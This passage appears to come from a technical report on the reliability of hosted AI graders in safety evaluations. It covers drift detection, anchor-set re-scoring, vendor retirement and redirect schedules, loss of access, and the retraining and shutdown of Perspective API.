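The researchers detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. This is encouraging for evaluators who pin OpenAI snapshots, although the result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year. On four Azure endpoints, the researchers found two changes, including one on gpt-4o. Four endpoints are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the test cannot distinguish between changes Microsoft made to the model, the software or the hardware.

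Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT once a day for 23 days on 53 endpoints, most of them inexpensive. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. This rate is higher than in the log-probability study, but the endpoints and the rules for counting a change were different.

One of the eight matched a public record. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. Chauvin and colleagues call the replacement "entirely different", while Together AI's documentation describes it as part of the same lineage. The company's rules don't allow automatic redirects when a new model behaves substantially differently. Customers instead get two weeks with both models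 available. A host may therefore require a much larger change than an evaluator would before calling it substantial.

In the second confirmed case that Leshin and colleagues describe, Stability Monitor flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. A month earlier, the researchers had compared several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2. The version hosted by Moonshot, its developer, showed no changes, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's version triggered an alert.

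In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 of the endpoints differed. Each audit cost less than $1. The study measured differences between hosts, not changes over time. An evaluator who moves a pinned open-weight model to another host should therefore test it again, even if the name is identical.

### What the tests can miss or misreport

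Apart from the Together AI and Parasail cases, nobody outside the providers knows which of these detections were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes found with log-probability tracking. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The number of missed changes is also unknown. The field studies are good evidence that hosted models change without notice, but they give only a rough idea of how often.

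The cheapest test needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI offered them for up to 20 tokens and Anthropic did not offer them. Support can also disappear, as it did on 24 September 2025, when OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

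B3IT works on more endpoints. Its developers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Models that reason before answering are harder to test because their first token belongs to the reasoning. B3IT failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the API hid that reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's restrictions on log-probabilities and temperature rule out both log-probability tracking and standard B3IT, so an evaluator who pins that model has to compare text samples.

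Changes that affect only some requests are harder to find. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies hosts that secretly answer a share of requests with a cheaper model. Because honest hosts also differ in their default system prompts and sampling settings, the paper adjusts each test to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted tests from Gao and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues never detected a 10% substitution. API-TAIL's own method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but it requires a local copy of the model. These results are probably too pessimistic for drift checks, since an evaluator comparing an endpoint's current and earlier outputs would want to detect a new default system prompt.

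All of the cheap tests use harmless prompts, and a prompt like the letter "x" won't trigger a safety classifier. If a vendor makes its classifier stricter, a grader may start refusing the most harmful transcripts while its log-probabilities on "x" stay exactly the same, so only a test with realistic transcripts can detect the change.

A detected change may also leave the grades unaffected. In the log-probability study, one alert on the host Chutes seems to have come from a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text, because the probabilities had not changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences on coding problems. After an alert, the evaluator therefore still has to check whether the grader's verdicts have shifted.

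### A two-stage routine

These strengths and limits suggest running a cheap test often and re-scoring an anchor set when the test finds a change. The anchor set is a fixed collection of stored transcripts that people have already labelled. Because the transcripts never change, any systematic shift in their grades must come from the grader or from how the evaluator uses it.

The evaluator prepares both stages on the day of pinning:

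1. **Choose the cheap test.** Use log-probability tracking if the API returns log-probabilities, B3IT if it allows temperature zero and shows the first token, and a comparison of text samples otherwise. Collect the reference sample through the same platform, region and account as the evaluation.
2. **Build the anchor set.** Include clearly harmful, clearly harmless and borderline transcripts, and have people label them. Choose some that are explicit enough to test the vendor's safety classifiers.
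3. **Grade the anchor set at least twice.** The differences between the two rounds show how much the grades vary when nothing has changed.
4. **Set a tolerance.** Decide in advance how large a shift in the grades would affect the conclusion.

The evaluator can then run the cheap test every day and immediately before and after each evaluation. If the test finds a change, the evaluator repeats it within a few hours to rule out a chance result or a brief fault. If the change persists, the evaluator pauses the evaluation, checks the vendor's changelog and re-scores the anchor set.

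Suppose the grader in the invented example changes under the same name, and its rate of false alarms on harmless transcripts rises from 4.8% to 10.4%. With 200 harmless transcripts in the anchor set, the number flagged would rise from about 10 to about 21. Typically, 12 verdicts might change from "harmless" to "harmful" and one might change the other way. If the grader had not changed, verdicts would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. With 50 harmless transcripts, the evaluator might see only three verdicts change, all in the same direction, and three changes would all go the same way by chance 25% of the time.

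The anchor set has to be larger when the result is close to a limit. The developer's 40 flags are eight below the 12% ceiling, so a rise of just over two percentage points in the false-alarm rate would bring the assistant to the ceiling. On 200 harmless transcripts, that rise would change only about four verdicts, too few to distinguish from chance. The developer would need an anchor set of 500 or more harmless transcripts, or could re-score all 400 original conversations and recount the flags.

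In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested how many anchors a monitoring system needs to tell whether a fall in scores came from a worse product or a changed grader. In one experiment, Li replaced a Gemini grader with a newer, slightly more lenient model, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, and one re-scored after every five new replies, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses about 200 grading calls to classify how a new version of a grader differs before anyone relies on it.

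Li also shows how repeated checks cause false alarms. Evaluators commonly compare recent anchor scores with the original ones after every new observation and raise an alert whenever the difference passes the usual 5% threshold. On data in which the grader never changed, this practice raised at least one alert in 75% of runs. Li's alternative keeps running scores that start at 1 and do not grow on average while the grader stays the same. Under that condition, each score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the evaluator checks. With ten such scores, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, and the observed rate was about 3%. An evaluator who prefers a simpler method can use a much stricter threshold, such as 0.1%, and require a second positive result before acting.

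The results of the two stages can disagree:

| Cheap test | Anchor grades | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Continue, and store both results with the evaluation |
| Change | Within the tolerance | Record the date, collect a new reference sample and continue |
| Change | Outside the tolerance | Treat the model as a new grader, and re-score every transcript graded since the last clean check |
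| No change | Outside the tolerance | Look for a new safety classifier, an edited grading template or a software update on the evaluator's side |

The evaluator can see the result in the last row only by sometimes re-scoring the anchor set when no alert has prompted it. This is worth doing before and after every major evaluation, since the cheap test can't detect a stricter safety classifier. Hosted safety graders have also changed without notice, as Perspective API did when Google retrained it. The evaluator should count refusals and unreadable verdicts separately from changed grades.

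After a change, the comparison with the human labels shows whether the grader has become more or less accurate. More frequent checks leave fewer transcripts to re-score after an alert. If the cheap test catches a change the first time it runs afterwards, the evaluator has to re-score at most about a day's transcripts with daily checks, or about a month's with monthly checks.

Attacker models and simulated users need a different second stage because they produce messages, not grades. The evaluator can store the openings of 50 or so test conversations and ask the model to write the next message in each one several times. Counting refusals is an easy way to detect a rise in them. To detect subtler changes, a frozen grader on the evaluator's own machines can rate how forceful each message is, or people can compare old and new messages without knowing which is which. If the messages have changed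 noticeably, the evaluator has to re-run some of the conversations.

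## Retirement dates and other ways of losing access

A drift check can show that a pinned model has changed, but it is no help once the vendor withdraws the model. Vendors usually publish a retirement date in advance, which gives the evaluator time to compare the model with a replacement. Evaluators can also lose access to a model that the vendor still sells to others, for example if the vendor suspends their account.

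### How much notice vendors give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring general models, and at least three months for image models and specialised variants such as coding models. It may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for every publicly released model. The cloud platforms set their own rules, even for models they resell.

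| Seller | Minimum notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | 6 months | They fail |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | They fail |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews; varies for stable models | They fail or go to a newer model |
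| Google Cloud | No fixed period | They usually fail |
| Azure, general models | Date set at launch, reminder 60 days before | They fail, or go to a newer model after an automatic upgrade |
| Azure, previews | 30 days | They fail or go to a newer model |
| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 6 months | They fail |
| Bedrock, models launched since then | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | They fail |

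Azure gives the earliest warning because Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a general model. That date is usually 18 months after launch, but Microsoft's June 2026 schedule gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only about a year. Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each model, usually a year after release. That date passed in October 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic could give 60 days' notice of the model's retirement at any time.

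Vendors do not always keep to their minimum notice periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. These appear to be general models, which should get six months' notice, but customers got three. OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires one, but it gives no such reason in its deprecation list. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Bedrock customers in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore had 34 days' notice before Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life, despite the six-month rule.

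The announcement may also fail to reach the evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a model, which may not include a team that runs its evaluation once a year. Anthropic advises customers of cloud platforms not to rely on an email. OpenAI's emails can also contain mistakes. A 2026 email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrongly included an embedding model. It also listed the alias gpt-4-turbo without the dated snapshot behind it, so readers had to guess whether the snapshot would be retired too.

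A short script that checks each model's retirement status is more reliable than watching for email notices. OpenAI's API has a shutdown_date field for each model, and the Azure and Bedrock APIs report a model's lifecycle stage. The evaluator can run the script every day alongside the drift check and search for both the alias and the snapshot.

### When requests go to a newer model

On the Gemini API, Google redirects requests for stable models as well as previews. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and announced on 8 October that requests for it were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the same day, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Jain and Sandhu used Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of their simulated users, so anyone who repeats their study through this API using the original model name will now get a different model.

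Google redirected requests for two more models on 1 December, after giving 29 days' notice. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Keeman and Keeman had used Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of three hosted graders to produce training data for aipsy-judge, their mental-health grader. They could not now extend that data in the same way through Google's API, and a script that requested Gemini 2.5 Flash would receive grades from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without an error.

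Gemini 4 Argon will have been available for only nine weeks. Google released it on 13 October as its most capable model and announced on 1 December that requests for it would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

A redirect can also invalidate a comparison between an old grader and its replacement. Suppose an evaluator compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 December. Because of the redirect, both names lead to the same model, so the two sets of grades agree almost perfectly, and the evaluator concludes that the replacement is safe to use.

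Google Cloud has its own retirement dates, separate from those of the Gemini API. Google says in its May 2026 rules that requests for a retired model typically return an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash as supported on 16 November, more than a month after the Gemini API began redirecting requests for them. An evaluator who needs either model could try Google Cloud, but would first need to check that it gives the same results as the Gemini API did.

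### Retirements that affect published evaluations

These are the most important recent and upcoming dates for evaluators. They apply to each company's own API.

| Model | Announced | Date of retirement or redirect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
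| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 days |

The January shutdown of OpenAI's older models affects many safety evaluations. GPT-4o-mini is the default supporting model in CyberSecEval 4 and the hosted grader in StrongREJECT, and Lim and colleagues used it to play a bank customer. Inspect Evals used GPT-4.1 for its published CyberSecEval 4 results. One study of repeated attacks pairs HarmBench's frozen classifier with a current grader, GPT-4.1-mini. JALMBench's main grader is a dated GPT-4o snapshot, although its users already have substitutes whose performance has been measured.

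Evaluators can also lose access to the models they test. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour and published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic retired both Claude models in June 2026, and o4-mini had a shutdown date of 23 October. After 14 January, nobody will be able to repeat either company's tests through the original APIs.

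The combination of models used in an evaluation can disappear quickly. Petri 2.0's published results depend on four models, which served as auditors and graders. Google shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, 11 days after announcing the shutdown, and redirected the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January. After OpenAI retires GPT-5.1 in April, none of the four will be available from the company that made it. The example command in Petri's current documentation uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic may retire as early as 5 February and 17 February 2027, respectively.

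Some of these models will stay available longer on other platforms. AWS will keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, more than four months after Anthropic retired it, although the price may rise from 8 January. Existing Bedrock customers can still generate the half of Petri 2.0's transcripts that depends on this model. Under its June schedule, Microsoft keeps GPT-5 on Azure until 6 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's shutdown, but retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 in October 2026, before OpenAI did. Evaluators should check each platform's dates separately and retest the model after switching platforms.

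Hosting platforms also remove open-weight models. AWS will remove Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B from Bedrock on 30 March 2027. JailbreakBench uses Llama 3 70B as its grader. An evaluator can run the weights elsewhere, but may need time to find another host and check its results.

### The closure of OpenAI's evaluation tools

A grader can become unusable even if its underlying model stays available. OpenAI's hosted evaluation service, Evals, let users store test items, configure graders and view results. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close the service. Existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November. The closure includes the graders built for these evaluations. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as a replacement.

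OpenAI set the same closing date for reusable prompts, which let users store instructions on its servers and refer to them by an identifier. An evaluator who kept a grading template there needed to copy it word for word. Google is also closing a whole grading service, Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

The vendor decides whether customers can train new fine-tuned graders and how long existing ones stay available. OpenAI will stop existing customers from creating new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, and it shuts down each fine-tuned model together with its base model. A team that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as a grader will lose it on 14 January, while a team that fine-tuned an open-weight model can keep using it. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 available on Azure until 14 October 2027, a year longer than the base model.

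### The last day for an overlap run

Before a model retires, the evaluator should do an overlap run, in which the old and new models do the same work, to compare their results. The evaluator can find the latest safe date for the run by counting back from the retirement date and allowing time for the work before and after the run.

Suppose the grader in the invented example is GPT-4.1, which retires on 14 January 2027, so the last full day of access is 13 January. The developer estimates it needs three weeks to choose a replacement and adapt the grading template, two days for the run, two weeks for people to read the transcripts on which the graders disagree, and a final week to repeat anything that went wrong.

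| Work | Time needed | Latest dates |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a replacement and adapt the template | 21 days | 1–21 December |
| Overlap run | 2 days | 22–23 December |
| People read the disagreements | 14 days | 24 December–6 January |
| Repeat runs with the old grader | 7 days | 7–13 January |

The overlap run must therefore start by 22 December, and the whole process by 1 December. The developer should start earlier, because the reading falls over Christmas.

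This plan takes 44 days. OpenAI gave 92 days' notice of the retirement, which leaves 48 days to spare. The 60 days Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.5 would leave 16 days. The 29 days Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 15 too few, and an evaluator who first learned of the Gemini 3.7 Flash redirect from the changelog would have had no time to carry out the plan. A developer who uses Google's models through the Gemini API should therefore choose and test a replacement when it first pins the grader.

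If the notice is too short to finish the comparison before the old model is retired, the developer should run the old model's part first. Before choosing a replacement, the developer can have the old grader score every stored transcript twice, and the anchor set too. The new grader can score the same transcripts later. The developer won't be able to score new transcripts with the old grader after it is retired, but will have the data needed for the comparison. Collecting data from an old attacker or simulated user takes longer because the model has to hold new conversations, and the vendor's rate limits may slow this down in the last few days.

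### The withdrawal of Codex in 2023

OpenAI gave researchers much less notice when it announced on Monday 20 March 2023 that it would discontinue Codex that Thursday. Codex was a model for writing computer code, available since 2021 as a free trial. jkronand (2023), a researcher who had been about to release a project that used Codex, wrote on Twitter that a year of papers in the field relied on the same model, code-davinci-002, and that their results were now much harder to reproduce.

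The newsletter AI Snake Oil made the fullest case against retiring Codex in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. It found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and considered this an undercount. It argued that when a researcher cannot reproduce a result with a newer model, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. OpenAI suggested GPT-3.5 as a substitute, but the newsletter replied that it was worse than Codex in some settings. The newsletter recommended open models for research. Some of the people who answered jkronand did too, but with less sympathy.

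OpenAI partly gave way and promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, which quotes its reply on Twitter: "We didn't realize how much people liked this model." Researchers had to apply for access, and AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI did not explain who qualified, how long approval would take or when the access would end.

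The model remained available for some time after its planned shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute fault on 2 June, more than two months after that date. OpenAI later listed the model again, with a new shutdown date of 4 January 2024. The protest seems to have given researchers about nine more months, but someone planning a study in March 2023 could not have counted on that.

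OpenAI and Anthropic now give much longer notice before retiring a model. The basic objection still applies, because longer notice gives researchers more time to finish their comparisons but does not let anyone repeat them after the model is retired.

### What continued access gives an evaluator

Some vendors preserve retired models or keep them available to certain customers. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with the number it serves.

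This commitment has little immediate value for outside evaluators because it does not give them the right to use the stored models. But it could help settle an important dispute. If a regulator questioned an old result that depended on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic could in principle load the weights and grade the transcripts again. The grades might still differ slightly unless Anthropic also reconstructed the old serving stack.

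Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users in its chat application and, by request, on the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to approve API requests "liberally". An evaluator who used Opus 3 as a grader can therefore apply for access and perhaps resume work. Anthropic kept the model available partly because users and researchers were unusually attached to it, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

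Some customers may be able to pay to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI says developers can in some cases do this by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for one customer, but they have to ask its sales team whether it is possible. AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the company that made the model, while Microsoft refuses all extensions on Azure. Dedicated capacity could suit a large developer whose safety case depends on one grader, but it would probably be too expensive for a university team that wants to check the developer's figures.

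AWS also stops selling new reserved capacity for a model once it announces the model's retirement, though customers who already have it can keep using it until the end date. An evaluator who wants reserved capacity should therefore ask about it when pinning the model and get the end date in writing.

### Losing a model that others can still use

Vendors often close a model to new customers before they retire it. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It said then that the models were not deprecated, but announced their deprecation 45 days later. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that being refused access contradicted the published retirement date. Azure normally closes a general model to new customers 12 months after launch, and Bedrock does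 so when it announces the model's retirement.

These rules matter most for independent checks. A developer that has used a grader for a year can continue, while an outside reviewer who opens an account to repeat the work gets an error. On Azure, even a new subscription within the same organisation counts as a new customer. Reviewers should set up access while the model is still open to new customers. On Bedrock, they also need to keep using the model, because customers may lose access during its notice period after 15 days without activity. A daily drift check should be enough to keep access.

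A vendor can suspend an account at any time. Attack prompts and harmful transcripts look like misuse to a vendor's monitoring systems, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports frequent account suspensions. One suspension can stop several evaluations if they share an account. In November 2026, Google Cloud introduced a label that lets resellers and applications with many users attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests, so that Google can act against one user without blocking the whole project. An evaluation team could label its red-teaming traffic this way, but the label does not permit it to send harmful text. Using separate accounts for attack generation and routine grading offers some protection, as does getting the vendor's written approval before the first run.

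Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed a more general solution, in which AI companies would commit to two safe harbors for good-faith safety research. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical one would protect them from account suspensions. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, independent bodies such as universities would help decide who qualifies. Suspended researchers would also get a fair appeal.

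The proposal mainly concerns researchers who test a company's own system. But when an evaluator uses Claude to attack another company's assistant, Anthropic would bear the risk of misuse while learning little about its own model. A safe harbor for evaluators would have to explicitly cover the use of models as attackers and graders.

Commercial rivalry can also end access. WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. It said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so OpenAI's safety work on Claude now depended on an exception that Anthropic had chosen to make. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and described testing other companies' models as standard practice. The two companies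 still published their tests of each other's models later that month.

A laboratory can lose access to a hosted model because of its location or ownership, as well as its conduct. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it does not support, including China. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own restrictions to companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A laboratory in Singapore could therefore lose access to the model it uses as a grader after a change of owner. International projects should check that every partner can use every hosted model, because partners without access can only re-analyse the others' scores.

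Governments can also bar their own staff from using a vendor's models. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic challenged the government in court. A federal team that used Claude as a grader would have had to plan for a replacement, even though the model was still on sale and had not changed. A second grader from another vendor, or an open-weight model, is a sensible precaution for evaluations that inform public decisions.

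### When the vendor has a stake in the result

The vendor of a hosted grader often sells AI systems that the same grader might assess. The vendor benefits if the grader is lenient with its own models and strict with its rivals'. The grader may treat them differently even if the vendor doesn't intend it, because it may make fewer mistakes on replies from its own model family, having learned to recognise their style.

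Small differences like this can decide a result. Suppose two assistants each produce 24 harmful conversations out of 400, and the grader catches 22 of them in both cases. It also wrongly flags 18 harmless conversations from its own vendor's assistant and 30 from the rival's. The vendor's assistant gets 40 flags, or 10%, and passes because it is under the 12% ceiling. The rival's gets 52, or 13%, and fails, although the two are equally dangerous.

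The vendor also decides when to update the serving stack, when to retire the grader and whether a rival may use it. It could end an unfavourable series of results by withdrawing the model, although cost is enough to explain the retirements described here. A developer that tests an unreleased system with a rival's grader also has a confidentiality problem, because it sends the rival examples of the system's behaviour.

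The developer's own choice of grader can introduce a similar bias. In Keeman and Keeman's comparison of hosted graders, Claude marked replies as failures about three times as often as Gemini did. A developer that tried both and reported only Gemini's grades would make its system look much safer. Reviewers should ask when the developer chose the grader and which others it tried.

Using graders from several companies, as Petri 2.0 did with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, makes it possible to see whether each grader favours its own company's models. The average of the three scores can still hide a bias, so evaluators should also publish the separate scores. Agreement between graders is weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

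The best check is a set of human labels that covers several model families. The evaluator calculates how often each grader misses harm and raises false alarms, separately for models from the grader's own vendor and for other models. To reliably detect the difference between 18 and 30 false alarms out of 376, the evaluator would need more than the 400 conversations in the example. A smaller study could still reveal a strong preference. When the result will support a safety case, the people who choose the grader and label the transcripts should not work for the developer or the grader's vendor.

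## The Perspective API: a grader retrained without notice, then shut down

The Perspective API is the best-documented case of a hosted grader that changed without warning and was then scheduled for shutdown. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online abuse, launched it in 2017 to help moderators of comment sections. Researchers later made it the standard grader for toxic language from AI models. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026.

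### What Perspective returns and why researchers adopted it

A user sends Perspective a short text and receives scores between 0 and 1 for up to six main attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used this moderation tool to grade language models. The researchers used Perspective's scores to select 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of its toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model under test receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations, which Perspective scores. A score above 0.5 counts as toxic. Three of the researchers checked the scores by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 human-written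 documents and 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2, so Perspective was somewhat less reliable on machine-written text.

The method spread quickly. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager, Lucy Vasserman, called Perspective the standard toxicity test for language models and said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it. Google's *GLaM* (2021) was one paper that did. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the large public benchmark HELM, used Perspective instead of newer and possibly better classifiers because researchers had already studied its weaknesses. HELM also published every model's outputs so that others could test how much its conclusions depended on the choice of classifier.

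*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data, while 83 compare other classifiers with it and 18 criticise it. The paper attributes Perspective's popularity to Google's reputation and to the tool being free, fast and unusually well documented. Once the main benchmarks had adopted it, researchers also needed it to compare their results with earlier ones.

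Using one tool for so many purposes made its mistakes hard to see. Perspective flags African-American English and harmless mentions of gay people too often. If a developer removes flagged text from a model's training data, the model learns less of that language. Perspective then gives the model a good score, partly because the model has learned to avoid whatever Perspective flags.

### What happened when researchers re-scored old results

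Perspective had no version numbers, so users could not pin a version. Jigsaw ran an announcement group but said that it could not report every update and that scores might change without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such changes by rescoring old texts with the then-current version.

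They re-scored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts labelled toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, although its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. The full sentences, which Gehman and colleagues had spread evenly across the scale, had moved towards the bottom:

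| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored outputs of all 37 models then in HELM. HELM had been public for only about six months, but it had scored each model when it joined, so different models had faced different versions of Perspective. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, 13 models' results changed. Because a model's rank depends on the others' results too, 24 models changed places. These are some of the largest changes, with the least toxic model ranked first:

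| Model | Toxic outputs, published | Toxic outputs, re-scored | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35th to 23rd |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32nd to 27th |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31st to 34th |
| Anthropic's model | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26th to 31st |

The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone choosing among the top ten would have lost little. In the middle of the table, many models scored so closely that a change of one or two percentage points could move a model twelve places.

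Re-scoring only part of the data can make the error worse. Many researchers kept the 2020 labels for the prompts and used fresh scores only for the continuations. For text-curie-001 on toxic prompts, this method changes the original 10.7% to the 9.0% in the table. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the prompts as well, the same stored outputs gave 12.8%. The figure probably rose because the 2020 labels had put thousands of harmless prompts in the toxic group, and harmless prompts seldom lead to toxic continuations.

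Old scores also distorted comparisons of detoxification methods, techniques for making a model's language less toxic. The 2022 paper on one method, UDDIA, copied competing methods' scores from a 2021 paper instead of re-scoring their outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the outputs with one version of Perspective. UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity, the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged across prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% only months after publication. But UDDIA looked worse relative to its competitors than in the published comparison, while DAPT, an older method that trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked better.

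Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, repeated one of their tests after a Perspective update. The toxicity rate barely changed, from 39.5% to 39.4%, but the rate of severe toxicity fell from 36.5% to 5.1% and the rate of identity attacks from 12.5% to 2.8%. An evaluator who monitored only the main toxicity score would have missed the update.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date they were scored, and that anyone comparing methods re-score all the outputs together. They advise the maintainers of benchmarks like HELM to keep a control set of texts and re-score it whenever they add a model. This control set would serve as an anchor set, and would have shown HELM's maintainers when to re-score earlier models.

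### Whether Jigsaw was right to retrain

As language changes, a classifier that never learns new slurs, emoji or deliberate misspellings will miss more abuse each year. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) gives these reasons for replacing the older models with a single multilingual one. The new model's main benefit was covering more languages. On Jigsaw's own English test, the old model scored 0.974 and the new one 0.977, where 1 is perfect. In Russian, the larger of two new versions equalled the old model's 0.907 and the smaller scored 0.896.

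Such small differences are consistent with a fall of almost half in the number of toxic prompts, because a classifier's scores can shift without changing its overall accuracy. The AUC of 0.97 that Gehman and colleagues report for the 2020 classifier depends only on how the classifier ranks toxic comments against harmless ones. If Jigsaw had halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same, but no text would have scored above 0.5.

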